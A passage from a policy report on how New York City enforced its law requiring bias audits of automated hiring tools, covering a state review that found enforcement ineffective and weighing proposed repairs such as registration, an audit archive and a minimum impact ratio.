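A lower risk of federal action gives employers less reason both to hide a bad audit and to fix the tool. An employer that adjusts its software to raise one racial group's ratio might also be accused of making decisions based on race, since the Justice Department objects to rules that push employers to do so. The audits in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show how employers have responded to the lower risk.

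## How the city enforced the law and how it could be repaired

Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law, but a regulator can question employers to find out. New York State inspectors reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, its first two years. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli released the results in December 2025. The inspectors found the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

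### How the inspectors tested the complaint system

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the method. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the inspectors may have been criticizing some of DCI's work.

The inspectors interviewed staff at DCWP, the Commission on Human Rights and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. They read DCWP's policies, examined its online complaint process and made test calls to 311, the city's general line for information and complaints. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

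An IT company's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that three of 12 test calls got through and that there were two real complaints in two years. By comparison, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received 2,494 complaints about worker protection in 2025 alone, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*.

Misrouted calls probably explain only part of that gap. If the city also lost three-quarters of real complaints, the two it received would mean that people made about eight. A more likely explanation is that applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone whether the law covers it. DCWP had done little outreach and had not looked into why complaints were so rare.

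### The 32 companies

DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The inspectors went over the same companies and found at least 17.

The 32 came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had published, so all of them had already posted an audit. The 17 potential violations that the inspectors found concerned the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and public posting. A low impact ratio would not have counted as a violation, because the law sets no minimum.

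The 17 problems are only potential violations, since nobody has ruled on them, and one company could account for several. Neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt break them down by company, so the share of the 32 companies that broke the law is unknown.

DCWP has a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and can ask the Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but it used neither in these checks. It also did not routinely check whether companies had renewed their audits. It could have done this without statistical skill by asking companies that posted no new report in 2024 whether they still used the tool.

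### DCWP's reply

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the inspectors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and a check on whether employers renew their audits. It also said it would consult the technology office and use interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documents.

However, it declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the inspectors had found, though it said it might look at some of them.

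DCWP said it relied mainly on complaints because it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first reason is weak because DCWP had received almost no complaints and had checked companies that had already published audits, so it would probably have missed any widespread non-compliance.

The second reason is more convincing. At the end of 2025, DCWP's labor office had 13 investigators and 18 attorneys, and the year's worker protection complaints came to about 190 per investigator. Still, writing to a few dozen large employers to ask what hiring software they use would add little to that load.

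### What the review adds to the 2024 study

The review suggests that some published audits fall short of the law, so the 18 employers whose audit reports Wright and colleagues found may not all have complied.

The review does not supply the missing violation rate, because all 32 companies had posted something. The inspectors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other employers and vendors that the law might cover, and they urged DCWP to follow such leads. DCWP had trouble finding violations where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter that also covered this review.

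Null compliance therefore affected the regulator as well as the public. It also gave companies a reason not to publish audits, since publishing one could put them on DCWP's list and they were otherwise safe unless someone complained.

### Whether DCWP can investigate without a complaint

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no "proactive investigatory or discovery powers" and that enforcement relies on complaints. This describes DCWP's practice well but understates what the department is allowed to do.

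Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP can also investigate and sue under powers from outside Local Law 144, and its commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale describes these powers mainly in connection with consumer protection, so it is less clear which of an employer's hiring records a subpoena could obtain. But when DCWP defended its approach, it told the inspectors that it lacked resources, and it did not cite a lack of authority.

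So the city could probably resolve many of the cases that researchers can't. Suppose the retailer in the earlier example says it gives a tool's score the same weight as two other criteria, but in a demonstration its recruiters sort 500 applicants by score and open only the first 50 resumes. The score then decides the outcome for the other 450, whatever its official weight, so the retailer needs an audit. An investigator could see this in an afternoon, but researchers couldn't find it by searching the retailer's website.

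### Enforcement under Commissioner Levine

Since the review, DCWP has gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. He took over in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, according to WilmerHale.

New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026) announced a September 30 talk by Levine on using "existing tools" to protect workers and consumers. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws. This emphasis should favor Local Law 144, which is already in force but little used.

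So far, though, the department is best known for other work. WilmerHale lists pricing, subscription cancellation, algorithmic decision-making and worker protection as Levine's early priorities. A new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers and will work on wage and hour cases, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

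As of early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly reported. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. Timko and Schmidt call such actions "rare", which implies there were some, but they describe none. DLA Piper and WilmerHale both advise employers to take stock of their hiring tools in case enforcement increases. The advice is sensible, although both firms sell help with compliance.

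The City Council does not seem close to amending the law. On October 5, 2026, its Committee of the Whole heard 106 speakers over ten hours on the risks of AI, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) gave the US Chamber of Commerce's views on the ten bills before the Council. He discussed seven individually and mentioned no change to Local Law 144.

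The bill closest to it is Introduction 2602, which would require third parties to validate AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them. If its definitions are as broad as Tomkowitz fears, the bill might also cover hiring tools, but it would impose a separate duty.

### Repairing the scope

Better enforcement would not remove the discretion that the law gives employers, which Wright and colleagues consider the most important thing to change. They propose that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output or how the developer built the tool. The bank and the retailer with the same software would then have the same duties.

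One cost, which Wright and colleagues acknowledge, is that employers would lose a reason to rely less on software.

In another objection from business, Tomkowitz argues that broad terms in the Council's bills, such as "AI model" and "chatbot", could cover routine software that poses little risk. He was not discussing Local Law 144, but his objection applies to this proposal too. If the law covered tools regardless of how they were built, a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by typing speed might need a yearly independent audit. The city could keep exempting formulas whose inputs and weights a person sets, but some employers would then argue that their software is such a formula.

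California's rules are broad in scope but impose lighter duties. The Civil Rights Council's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover computational processes that make employment decisions or help people make them. They exclude ordinary software such as spreadsheets unless it makes the decision. Employers must keep the data for four years, and evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case. The rules require no yearly audit or published results, so applicants learn even less than in New York, but investigators and plaintiffs have records to examine. State scrutiny of hiring tools was increasing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

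### Registration before use

Even if the law had a broader scope, a missing audit could mean that the employer has no scoring software. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. They cite the Federal Audit Clearinghouse and the federal government's inventory of its own AI uses as similar registries. A recruiter who knew that the company scored applicants could then check the registry for the company's audit, and a missing entry would be good evidence of a violation.

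Registration could delay new tools, and someone would have to decide whether each audit is compliant. Tomkowitz makes a similar objection to Introduction 2602, saying required validation could work as a "pre-deployment approval system" even for low-risk software. The city could accept filings without approving them, which would be quicker but would let bad audits through. The department found one problem where inspectors found at least 17, so it would need more expertise to do better.

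A Connecticut law on layoffs suggests a simpler approach. Since October 1, 2026, employers carrying out mass layoffs have had to disclose in writing whether AI contributed to them (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). An employer that did not use AI must say so, which means that one that discloses nothing has failed to comply.

New York could likewise require larger employers to state each year whether they use software to score applicants and, if they consider it exempt, why. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues propose this. The requirement would create paperwork for employers that have nothing to disclose, and some employers would answer falsely. But DCWP would have a list of employers to check, and could distinguish those that use no scoring software from those that have exempted themselves.

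### A public archive of audits

Both groups of researchers want a central repository of audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send each audit to the agency and also post it at a standard web address that includes the law's name and the year. The files would be machine-readable and give the tool's version, the date of its first use and the period the data cover.

They would also require employers to keep old audits online. Some employers and auditors erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The team dropped one report from its dataset because the report disappeared from the web before they had saved a proper copy.

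This is probably the cheapest repair. The city would pay for a website and some staff, and employers would send in a document they already have to publish. The main objection is that a searchable archive would increase employers' legal risk by helping plaintiffs find low ratios, including old results for tools that employers have since fixed. Version numbers would help readers tell old results from current ones. But an archive cannot show who failed to file, so it would not end null compliance on its own.

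### Better measurements

Several of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations concern the audits themselves.

- Auditors would measure disparities at every point in the range of scores, which would reveal a tool that looks fair at the median but not among the top 20 applicants.
- They would report results for applicants of unknown race or sex and calculate how far the missing data could move each ratio.
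- They would explain how they pooled and filtered the data.
- They would get more access to the tool, for example through an interface that lets them run their own tests without seeing the vendor's proprietary model.
- They would test for bias against more groups, including by age, disability and pregnancy.
- They would follow published guidelines when they declare that a tool has passed.

The employer would also name the people responsible for the tool and explain how it acts on the results.

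These changes would make audits more expensive, and vendors may resist giving auditors more access. Auditing the wider list of groups would also require data that employers often lack. Most audits are already missing the race or sex of some applicants, and many people will be even less willing to tell an employer about a disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues accept that many of their proposals would be hard to carry out, and that even adopting all ten would probably not be enough.

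### A minimum impact ratio

Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even if it is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt".

A minimum impact ratio of 0.8 for every group would have a large effect, since more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of those low ratios may reflect chance, and when a group is small, one person's result could cause an employer to lose its tool. Setting a minimum group size would reduce this problem but leave small groups, such as Native American applicants, without protection.

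A minimum would also give employers and auditors more reason to choose flattering data. Wright and colleagues note that measurements tend to become less reliable when decisions depend on them, and that air pollution researchers have found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. If the city sets a minimum before it improves the audits, employers could meet it with random test data, which some auditors have already used. A minimum would also push employers toward the race-based adjustments that the Justice Department objects to.

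### Protection for employers that disclose

The safe harbor that Wright and colleagues discuss would give employers less reason to hide low ratios.

If publishing a ratio of 0.4 protected an employer from lawsuits, the applicants the tool treated worst would lose their legal remedy. A narrower protection could bar plaintiffs from using the published audit but let them obtain the hiring data through the courts. The city could also protect only employers that publish a low ratio and then fix or drop the tool. That condition would fit better with a minimum ratio.

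The city cannot grant immunity from federal law. Only Congress or, to a lesser extent, federal agencies could create a safe harbor for federal claims.

### Figures for human reviewers

Wright and colleagues would require employers to publish the same figures for human reviewers, so that applicants could compare them with the tool's. They would also give every applicant the right to choose human review.

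If few applicants choose human review, the ratio for that group will mean little. Suppose recruiters advance five of ten men and four of ten women. The women's ratio is 0.8, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1.0. Applicants who choose human review may also differ from those who don't, so a gap between the two ratios would not prove that either method was fairer.

Employers could get better figures by having recruiters review a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. With 1,000 applications, this would take a lot of the recruiter time that employers buy the software to save. It could also produce evidence of human bias, so employers would probably resist it at least as strongly as they resist publishing audits of their software.
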